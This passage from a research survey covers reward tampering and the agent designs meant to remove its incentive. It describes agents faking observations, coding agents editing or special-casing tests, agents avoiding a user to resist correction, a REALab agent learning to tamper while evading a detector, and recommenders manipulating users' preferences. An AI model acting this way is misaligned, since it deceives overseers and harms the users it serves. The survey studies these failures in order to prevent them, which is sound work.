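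The optimal standard agent steps on the diamond tile until fake diamonds fill its view, then goes to the goal area because the reward function counts only diamonds that appear to be there. It does not need to move the real diamond. This is input tampering, like the bucket in the tomato garden.

To show this in a diagram, Everitt and colleagues add a node Θᴼ for the relation between the world and the observation. The observation O depends on both the state and this relation, and the reward depends on the observation. The tampering path is

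A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

and Claim 6 is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function's inputs. Both claims concern agents capable enough to find and use such paths, and whether trained systems do so is an empirical question. The same paper analyzes several designs that remove the paths.

### The intended range

Besides faking diamonds, an agent can exploit a reward function by going to a state where the function gives too much reward. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming, and it doesn't require falsifying anything. Special-casing a weak test is an example.

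The paper is not quite consistent about the boundary between gaming and reward tampering. Its introduction excludes gaming from reward tampering, but it later describes input tampering as a type of gaming in which false input fools the reward function. The later account is easier to apply. It requires checking whether the agent has changed the relation between the facts that matter for the task and the input the reward function receives.

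Some changes to that relation are harmless. When an agent turns its head, a diamond moves to another part of the image or leaves it, as the designers expected. A robot that wipes dust off its lens also changes the relation, and its designers would presumably welcome the change. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation outside its "intended range".

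The equations do not define this range, because Θᴼ is a variable with several possible values, none of them marked as permitted. In the grid, Everitt and colleagues stipulate that any fake item is outside the range. The path test cannot identify the range either, because turning the head, wiping the lens and taping a picture to it all affect reward through the same path, from action to Θᴼ to observation to reward. A designer who removed all of the agent's influence on Θᴼ would prevent the harmless changes as well as the tampering.

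The designers also have to choose which facts matter. Suppose an agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the relation between the image and the complete state of the world is unchanged, but the image's relation to the real diamond's position has changed. This is why the definition refers to task-relevant features.

Reward function tampering needs a similar judgment about what counts as the reward function. If the settings tiles in the grid were just part of a game, stepping on them would be a clever move rather than tampering. The practical difference between the two kinds of tampering is that reward function tampering is easier to check for. A developer can run the reward function on any string of data and inspect the result, but nobody can put the world into arbitrary states to see what a camera would record.

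### One camera or two

When the agent looks through the same camera as the reward function, each observation affects the reward in two ways. It goes directly into the reward calculation, which gives the agent a reason to fill it with fake diamonds. It also informs the agent's next action, which affects later rewards. This gives the agent a reason to keep the observation accurate, because it can't see where anything is if fakes cover its whole view.

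Everitt and colleagues conclude that sharing the observation weakens the incentive to tamper. Some incentive remains, since the optimal agent in their grid still tampers, presumably because it can remember the way to the goal area.

If the reward function and the agent use separate cameras, the conflict disappears. The reward function's observation has only a direct path to the reward, while the agent's observation affects the reward only through the agent's actions. The agent can tape diamonds to the reward function's lens and keep its own clear, so its net incentive to tamper is stronger. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner had a similar advantage, because it could fake the reward and still watch for threats. A coding agent is usually in this position too. After rewriting a test file, it still knows what the file used to contain and can read the code it was supposed to fix.

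### The same diagram for a judge

The diagram carries over to a language model whose reward comes from a judge. Let the decision D be everything the model writes and does in one attempt, including any commands it runs. Y is the answer it submits, C is the context the judge reads alongside the answer, such as a rubric or a reference solution, J is the judge itself, and R is the reward. The arrows are:

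- task ⇢ D, a dotted arrow, because the model reads the task before it acts
- D → Y → R, because the model produces the answer and the judge scores it
- D → C → R, because the model can alter the context and the judge relies on it
- J → R, because a different judge might give a different score

Another circle, Q, stands for the real quality of the answer. An arrow runs from Y to Q, but none runs from Q to R, because the judge's only information about quality comes from what it reads.

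The context C lies on a directed path from the decision D to the reward, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on C. This is the input tampering from the second grid, with the context in place of the camera image. The judge J has no arrow from D, so the model has no such incentive on J. If the model could overwrite the judge's program, a new arrow from D to J would also allow reward function tampering. The path through C is the same for honest and dishonest changes. A model that has to attach its test logs changes C whether the logs are real or invented, so the designers again have to specify the intended range.

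Locking the context files removes the arrow from D to C, but D can still affect C through the answer, Y. Some systems write the rubric after reading the answer, or retrieve examples that resemble it. The context then depends on the answer, which leaves the path D → Y → C → R. To rule out the incentive, a designer also has to remove the arrow from Y to C.

To show drift, the diagram needs a second copy for a later attempt, with its own context C′ and reward R′ and an arrow from D to C′. When training scores each attempt separately, only R counts as the utility of D, so C′ is not on any path to that utility. If training instead credited D with the sum of R and R′, the path D → C′ → R′ could give the policy an incentive to influence C′.

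*MONA* (2025) applies the same reasoning within a single multi-step task. MONA is a training method in which the reward for each action depends on its immediate result and an overseer's approval of its likely consequences, but not on later rewards. *MONA* proves that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by convincing a human rater that a bad action will turn out well. A judge with a locked context can be exploited in a similar way, because good answers and merely persuasive ones both earn their reward along D → Y → R.

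## Agent designs that remove the incentive, 2019 to 2021

When a diagram shows a tampering path, designers can change what the agent maximizes so that the path no longer leads to it. Designers could instead protect the reward process from the agent, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defenses. They analyzed four designs that remove the incentive to tamper. Other researchers had already proposed most of them, often without saying exactly what the designs prevent or under what assumptions.

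Three of the four designs use one or both of two tactics. The first scores future outcomes with the current version of a variable, so the agent gains nothing by changing later versions. The second makes the reward depend on a variable the agent cannot influence.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

At time k, a standard agent maximizes a sum in which each later reward comes from whatever reward function is in place by then:

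Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t)

Here S_t is the state of the world at a later time t, and Θ_t stands for the reward function's settings at that time. Current-reward-function optimization, the design that goes back to Schmidhuber, replaces this sum with

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k)

The agent predicts the states that each plan would lead to and scores them all with Θ_k, the current settings of its reward function. Overwriting the reward function later therefore gains the agent nothing, and its actions can't change Θ_k, which is set before it acts.

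The agent now maximizes a different function at each step, so its later actions can undo its earlier ones. If the user corrects the settings halfway through an episode, the agent may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency, or TI, and distinguish agents that consider it from agents that ignore it.

A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow the later settings. This leaves an indirect path from its first action to its reward:

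A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

R₃ scores the later state using today's settings. The agent gains by preserving those settings, since its later actions will then serve its present goal. In the grid from the previous section, suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the starting settings wrongly reward rocks. Under those settings, the agent scores 2 per step if it avoids the user and delivers the rocks. If it meets the user, it will later deliver only the diamond, for a score of −1. If it changes both settings to +1, it will later deliver everything, for a score of 1. It therefore avoids the user and the settings tiles, and gathers rocks. This agent no longer has an incentive to rewrite its reward function, but it does have a reason to resist correction by avoiding the user, which also counts as tampering.

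A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current settings will govern all its later actions. In the grid, it plans to deliver the rocks by the shortest route, which crosses the user's tile. When it steps on that tile, the user corrects the settings, and the agent then gathers diamonds as intended. The agent is correctable because it did not foresee the correction. It is also indifferent to being corrected. If the user stood away from its route, it would have no reason to go to the user and would keep delivering rocks.

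These results depend on three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the settings, the agent may change them to convince others that it will cooperate.
- It is uninformative, which means that its settings tell the agent nothing about how the world will respond to its actions. Otherwise the agent may change them to learn from the user's reaction.
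- It is state-based, which means that it scores the state of the world and not the later settings. A function that gave points for having certain settings tomorrow would give the agent a reason to bring those settings about.

Claim 2 is that, under all three assumptions, a TI-considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function. Claim 3 requires only the private and state-based assumptions, because the agent plans as if it will never see the later settings. Everitt and colleagues prefer neither agent in general, because a TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents and a TI-ignoring agent lets the user change it.

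Critics of the analysis object that it separates the reward function too neatly from the rest of the world. On a real computer, the actions that affect an agent's goal are a subset, with no clear boundary, of the actions that affect everything else. However, only the analyst needs the separation, because the agent just has to be able to run its current reward function on the states it predicts.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) later tested the idea in practice by applying it to standard algorithms that learn from stored experience. When a new experience brings a reward that the agent's model did not predict, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies' behavior using the agent's current estimates of return, and discards the experience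 if learning from it would lower the score. If those estimates are within ε of the true return, the method discards any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε.

In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to 10. Over ten runs, the standard learner hacked the reward, while the filtered one did about as well as an agent trained on the intended reward. The filtered learner had help, because it first practiced in a version without the switch and so started with sound estimates. An agent with bad early estimates would presumably protect those too, as the TI-considering agent protects its preference for rocks. In the tomato-watering task, the researchers also helped the filtered learner by scoring its behavior with a model of the world in which the bucket causes no illusion.

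### Learning a goal that the agent cannot steer

Instead of ignoring future corrections, an agent can treat them as information about what its designers want. But if it learns its goal while pursuing it, it may steer the learning toward a goal that is easy to achieve. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when this can happen. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is riggable if the average reward function it arrives at,

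Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

depends on the agent's policy π. A stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable. Then the environment μ determines how likely each reward function is, and the history serves only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Succeeding as a banker gives a reward of 10, and succeeding as a doctor gives a reward of 1.

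- If the parents are sure to agree, but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence the result, since the parents may disagree.
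- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

An agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but influenceable. Suppose a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goal so that it will want the other side to win. The probability that it will want White to win is still one half, so the process counts as unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

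A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than another under every reward function. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the career. A child who knows both answers will still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available to a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 point under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They proved that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that every riggable process would lead to it under some relabeling of the reward functions.

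Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In one, direct learning, the agent maximizes the intended reward function itself, which it never observes. It starts with a prior probability for each possible function and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as the user provides data. The agent can affect the data but not the intended function. Under the same three assumptions, with the data in place of the settings, every path from the data to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is therefore to make them more informative about the intended function (Claim 4). In rocks and diamonds, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

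In direct learning, the designer has to specify how the agent's data relate to the intended reward, for example by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally. The agent can't learn this relation from experience because it never sees the intended reward. The assumption doesn't hold for data that the agent has tampered with, and if it is wrong in other ways, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

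The alternative is a counterfactual reward function, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize the reward function that someone will write in the envelope an hour from now, it can write that function itself. It gains nothing by writing its own if it is instead told to maximize the function that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on. More generally, the designer picks a fixed safe policy, and the agent works out which reward function would have resulted if that policy had chosen its actions. The agent then uses that function to score the states it expects its real actions to produce.

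Claim 5 is that, under the original three assumptions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. In the rocks and diamonds example, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that following that policy would have produced a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

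The agent can learn to make this prediction if the user would respond the same way in the real and the hypothetical case, which avoids having to specify how the data relate to the intended reward. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, such as one prompted by the agent's own misbehavior.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual design with Q-learning in a small grid based on the career example. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The safe policy goes straight to the mother, so her answer defines the correct career. The table gives the reward of the best policy each agent learned. An agent that asks nobody still assigns equal probability to each career.

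| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", both known | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", known | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

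When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking because an answer would have removed its half-credit for the money. The counterfactual agent used what it already knew about the mother's answer. When the agents knew that the parents would agree, but not on which career, both agents learned to ask the father and follow his answer.

The two groups describe learning in different formal terms. Armstrong and colleagues let the learned reward function depend on the whole history, while Everitt and colleagues divide the agent's observations into states, which the reward function scores, and data about the reward function. One can translate between the two, because the environment in Armstrong's version corresponds to both the environment and the intended reward function in Everitt's. Armstrong and colleagues count both of Everitt's designs as uninfluenceable and compare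 riggability to an incentive to tamper with feedback.

The diagrams also show that an agent with an "uninfluenceable" learning process, which it can't steer, may still want to speed up its learning, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the tactics, so that the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that the process itself will change. It then has no reason to stop the user from replacing a process that causes trouble.

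### Rewarding the whole history or the agent's beliefs

These designs protect the reward function but not its inputs. If the reward function counts the diamonds in a camera image, an agent that evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function can still raise its score by taping fake diamonds to the lens.

One remedy is to compute the reward from the whole history of actions and observations instead of the latest image. Claim 7 is that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids the input-tampering problem. The proof is that the history includes every action, so the function can give reward only as long as those actions match the working policy. In the lens version of rocks and diamonds, it would reward an agent for taking one step up, stepping to the right and stopping, but not for a detour to the fake-diamond tile.

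Everitt and colleagues concede that such a function is of little practical use, because anyone who could write it could more easily program the policy directly. A useful function would have to reward success however the agent achieved it, which is hard if the agent can falsify the evidence. History-based rewards also can't prevent an agent from replacing its reward function, since the old function can't penalize the agent once a new one is in place.

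The other remedy develops Hibbard's proposal to compute reward from the agent's model of the world. An agent that plans ahead keeps a belief state, a summary of its history that it uses to predict what it will observe. A belief-based reward function scores this belief state. An agent that remembers taping a fake diamond to its lens can believe that the real diamond is still where it was, so the fake one adds nothing to its score.

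The agent might instead change how it forms beliefs. One predictive model could represent "90 percent sure of state 1" as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function computed from these numbers would encourage opposite behavior after a switch between the models. Everitt and colleagues again score the future with the current model. A TI-considering agent may want to preserve its current predictive model (Claim 8), while a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence later ones (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

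Even then, the design works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can seek out belief states that the function misinterprets. The beliefs also have to track the task, and training a model to predict observations doesn't encourage it to represent facts that never affect those observations. In the lens grid, training does encourage the model to track the real diamonds, because the agent's view is clear at first and adding a fifth fake item clears it again, so tracking them improves prediction. If the fakes never came off, training might encourage this less.

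A TI-ignoring agent can use both its current reward function and its current predictive model. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, neither kind of tampering is an instrumental goal for an agent that uses both.

### A simulated world where the reward is an object

Everitt and colleagues called for tests of such designs in settings where tampering is possible. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a platform for this purpose, in which an agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world and collects apples. In an ordinary simulation, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the world can affect. REALab instead stores each piece of feedback in a register, a physical object in the simulation.

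The standard register is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them represents a number. To record a reward, the feedback program moves one of them, the offset block, to the matching position, and the agent then reads the distance. Pushing the offset block falsifies one reading, but pushing the other block, the base block, also falsifies all later readings, because the program still places the offset block relative to the base block's original position.

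The underlying model is a Markov decision process with corruptible feedback. At each step, the agent may submit a query K along with its action. The true feedback is D = δ(S, K), but the agent observes

c(S′, K, D)

where S′ is the next state and c is the corruption function. The environment designer sets the true reward, which serves only to evaluate the agent. The agent designer chooses the feedback δ, which could be a reward, a demonstration or advice about an action. This division of roles addresses a weakness that Kumar and colleagues saw in the earlier gridworlds, where the environment fixed a misleading reward and left unclear how an agent could learn a different one from it.

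Kumar and colleagues measure tampering as the difference between the number the program wrote and the number the agent read. They have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from accidental tampering, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

REALab could not test current-reward-function optimization because that design sends the agent a whole reward function, and a two-block register holds only one number. Agents could also collect apples without discovering that the blocks move, so the researchers had to adjust how far away the registers were. Kumar and colleagues consider tampering harder to avoid in the real world, so a design's failure in REALab is much stronger evidence about how it would do there than its success.

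### Asking about one action while taking another

The experiments in REALab tested a different remedy, which builds on the decoupled feedback of 2017. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, replaced the reward with a supervisor's approval, a rating of how desirable an action is once its long-term consequences are taken into account. The agent therefore only has to maximize the rating at each step. At every step, their policy-gradient algorithm does the following:

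1. It draws an action a from the policy and, independently, a query k from the same policy.
2. It takes action a and asks the supervisor to rate k.
3. It reads the rating, which a may have corrupted.
4. It makes k more or less likely according to the rating, and leaves a alone.

The analysis assumes that tampering adds the same amount, c_{s′}, to the rating of any query. The expected update is then

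E[(δ(s, k) + c_{s′}) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c_{s′}] E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product because the algorithm draws a and k independently. One factor is the average of ∇log π(k | s), which is always zero, so on average the agent learns as it would from uncorrupted ratings.

For example, suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1, tampering deserves 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent reads next. An ordinary approval agent reads 1 after honest work and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that tampers in 10 percent of its actions raises the average rating of every query by 1, so ratings average 2 for queries about honest work and 1 for queries about tampering. The agent learns to work honestly, even though the supervisor doesn't know that any tampering occurred.

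Decoupling can fail in a way that the objective alone doesn't reveal. In a Q-learning version, whenever the policy favors tampering during training, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more. More of the inflated ratings therefore go to queries about tampering, although those queries didn't cause them. Uesato and colleagues corrected this by giving larger updates to rarer queries. When they ran each algorithm 100 times on the example above, the corrected version favored honest work more than 80 percent of the time in 98 runs, the uncorrected version in 15 and ordinary approval learning in none. The two decoupled versions received the same kind of feedback, so Uesato and colleagues argue for analyzing the learning algorithm as well as the function it appears to maximize.

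The main test, run in REALab, was a task called Unlock Door. Small apples were worth 1 each, and standing on a sensor opened the way to a large apple, which was worth 10 and ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
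| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that no action can corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the registers and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Switching to approval produced most of the improvement, before any decoupling. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to walk toward a register, so it tampered only when collecting apples brought it close to one. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half, to 6 percent. This matches the rate of the agent trained on true rewards, which had nothing to gain from the registers. *MONA* later used a similar combination of short-sighted optimization and far-sighted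 approval.

An agent penalized for tampering may learn to evade detection. The detector flagged every episode in which a standard agent that was new to it tampered. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

Decoupling made less difference in a second task, Seek-Avoid, where the researchers had trained the simulated supervisor to disapprove of tampering. The standard agent tampered in 68 percent of episodes, while every approval agent, decoupled or not, tampered in 3 percent or fewer. In 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, decoupled policy gradients always reached at least 80 percent of the supervisor's return, while ordinary approval did so in 35 percent.

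The approval in these experiments came from an unusually good supervisor, a neural network trained on the true rewards. The main runs took roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate. People may also find it hard to rate actions that the agent doesn't take, because they never see the results. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the ratings given to queries about that same action, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. Decoupling might still work if the agent rarely tries such actions, but Uesato and colleagues did not prove this.

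### A badly specified reward stays bad

None of these designs ensures that the original reward is a good one. Everitt and colleagues leave that problem open, and the REALab experiments assume that the feedback is accurate until the agent corrupts it. A coding agent that scores every plan with the original tests has no reason to edit those tests, but it can still pass them by special-casing the two leap days they check. Decoupled approval likewise trains an agent to do whatever the supervisor approves of, including work that only looks good.

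Protecting an agent's settings can make a bad specification last longer. The TI-considering agent keeps gathering rocks because it protects its mistaken settings from the user who would correct them. The TI-ignoring agent accepts a correction, but someone must first notice the mistake.

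## When the reward depends on a person who can be changed, 2020 to 2024

Most of the designs from 2019 to 2021 assume that there is a settled fact about what the user wants. Uninfluenceable learning, for example, treats the intended reward function as something no action can change. But people change their minds, and the system in training may cause the change. When a reward comes from clicks, ratings or replies, the person who gives them is part of the reward context, and the policy can affect that person's preferences, beliefs or mood.

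### A recommender that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A news recommender, for example, can change who uses the service by showing inflammatory stories that drive moderate readers away. It can also change what its existing readers like to click. Either change can make clicks easier to predict. Some shifts are welcome. A good collision-warning system makes drivers brake, so the crashes it predicts don't happen.

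In their terms, an incentive is present if some behavior would raise the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner would learn that behavior given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. A causal influence diagram can help determine only whether an incentive is present, because whether it is revealed depends on the training algorithm.

In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

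| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next step's reward by 1. The designers want the agent to consider only the current reward, so it should defect. As in their prediction test, ordinary training produced the intended behavior. Adding population-based training, the outer loop that copies the best learners over the worst, often produced agents that cooperated, especially when the population was large.

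Q-learning, also set to ignore future reward, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs from one specially chosen starting point. It estimates an action's value by averaging the rewards received for it. The agent usually repeats its last move, so most of its cooperation came right after cooperation, which earns 0, and most of its defection came right after defection, which earns −0.5. Its estimated value for cooperation was therefore about as high as for defection, even though no update counted an action's effect on the next step.

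The researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender picks the top article on the page, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing an article always makes that type of reader more interested in similar ones. The more a type of reader likes the top article, the more likely readers of that type are to return. A small neural network learns to predict the clicks.

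Because of these rules, readers would drift even if no learner gained by changing them. Adding population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and readers' interests faster and more. Better prediction could explain part of this, since an accurate recommender keeps showing readers the same kind of article, so the researchers also compared training with and without it at equal accuracy. Above 60 percent accuracy, there was still more change with population-based training, but at low accuracy there was less. This suggests that the outer loop favored recommenders that had made their readers more predictable, so some of the drift was influence for which the recommenders got credit.

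Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation, where the readers in different copies become less alike and the best recommendations can differ from copy to copy.

### Whose preferences count

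In the news simulation, success means predicting clicks, and changes in taste are a side effect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what a system should maximize when a person's own standards change. They extended the Markov decision process to a dynamic-reward version:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world and A is the set of actions. A "cognitive state" θ includes anything that affects how the person judges events, and Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next state of both the world and the person, so one action can change both. R_θ is the person's reward function in cognitive state θ. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous",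 and the designers have to choose which of those reward functions count.

In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob scores these actions as follows:

| Bob's state when he scores the action | Exposing him | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
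| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system's reward is the sum of the scores Bob gives each action at the time, much as a recommender adds up clicks. If the system exposes Bob at every step, it gets −100 for the first exposure, because he has not yet changed, and 100 for each later one. Over H steps the total is 100H − 200, compared with 10H for doing nothing.

| Number of steps | Always exposing him | Always doing nothing |
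|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

From three steps on, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he initially wanted the system never to do.

A defender of this objective could reply that if the change were that bad, Bob would have scored it lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the later Bob could then raise his own scores to outweigh the earlier ones, and the two could go on adjusting their scores forever. Adding the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs.

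Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts in his natural state, because every exposure then scores −100. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep exposing him. If he lost interest, it would draw him back, because his new preferences wouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Updating the system's record of his preferences from time to time may not help, since a conspiracy theorist will ask for more conspiracy theories. The TI-ignoring agent has the same problem, because it always plans with the current reward function.

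Maximizing a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate it. If the assistant maximizes his initial preferences, it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the reward under his new preferences is −10 per step.

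Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, two of them their own: the constrained version of real-time reward and ParetoUD.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His at that step | Expose him, from three steps on | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | His at the end | Expose him | Ignores his earlier objections |
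| Initial | His at the start | Leave him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | His at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | May rule out almost any action |
| Myopic | His now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone, unless he is a conspiracy theorist | Misses later harm |
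| Privileged | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Leave him alone | May permit only inaction |

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies, because his natural self objects to any exposure.

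Carroll and colleagues conclude from the comparison that every objective either permits undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful in many. They suspect that no definitive notion of the best policy exists when preferences change, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without such a notion.

### Short and long horizons

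Bob was safe under the real-time objective as long as the system planned no more than two steps ahead. This suggests shortening the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward, as MONA does for multi-step tasks. A short horizon can prevent some influence, because a strategy that needs ten steps to increase reward can't do so within five.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the Bob result for deterministic problems in which the person has two possible reward functions and can't change back. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best available without it, the real-time objective favors the change once the horizon is long enough.

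A recommender can influence its users without planning ahead. If it optimizes only for immediate engagement, it will show clickbait that raises engagement now, even if that makes users distrust the service later. A recommender with a longer horizon can learn to avoid this later loss, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon may also let a recommender learn to make its users addicted.

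Influencing the person can also yield more reward than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. In another of their examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing the person earns −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Over five steps, influence earns a total of 4 and inaction earns 5. Over six steps, influence earns 10 and inaction earns 6, and influence stays ahead through fifteen steps. At sixteen steps it falls behind, 15 to 16. A designer who tested this system only at five and sixteen steps would find no incentive to influence the person.

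The final objective creates an incentive for influence even at a horizon of one. If Bob judges an exposure after it has changed him, it scores 100, while inaction scores 10. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the usual way of training language models on human preferences, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

### Leaving one route out of the objective

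In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose keeping the long horizon but giving the agent no credit for reward it gains by changing the person. They divide the state of the world into a robust part S and a "delicate" part Z. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

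An ordinary agent picks the action a with the highest expected return, including whatever a does to Z. A path-specific objective instead scores a by

U(a, Z_ā)

Here Z_ā is the value the delicate state would have had if the agent had taken a default action ā. The rest of the world still responds to the actual action a. In the earlier comparison of two outputs, using Z_ā keeps the gain from the work and drops the gain from changing the context. In the diagram, it cuts every arrow through which the action can reach Z, which removes the instrumental control incentive on Z.

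Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent barges the person into a river and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate and the objective holds it fixed at "on the path", barging gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it can still respond to changes in the delicate state even though it gains nothing by causing them.

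The researchers also reran Krueger's news simulation with readers' interests as the delicate state. They tried three ways of estimating what those interests would have been without the recommender's influence:

- keep the interests at their starting values
- simulate how they would change under random recommendations
- assume that each reader's favorite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step

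All three reduced the change in interests by a similar amount, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. Readers' loyalty changed as much as before, which the researchers intended because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty through good service.

The simulated readers' interests still changed somewhat. Even a completely random recommender caused some change, because the readers always become more interested in what they see. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues have no general way to prove stability. They point out that earlier remedies, including decoupled approval and current-reward-function optimization, are special cases of their method and also assume stability.

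The method has other costs:

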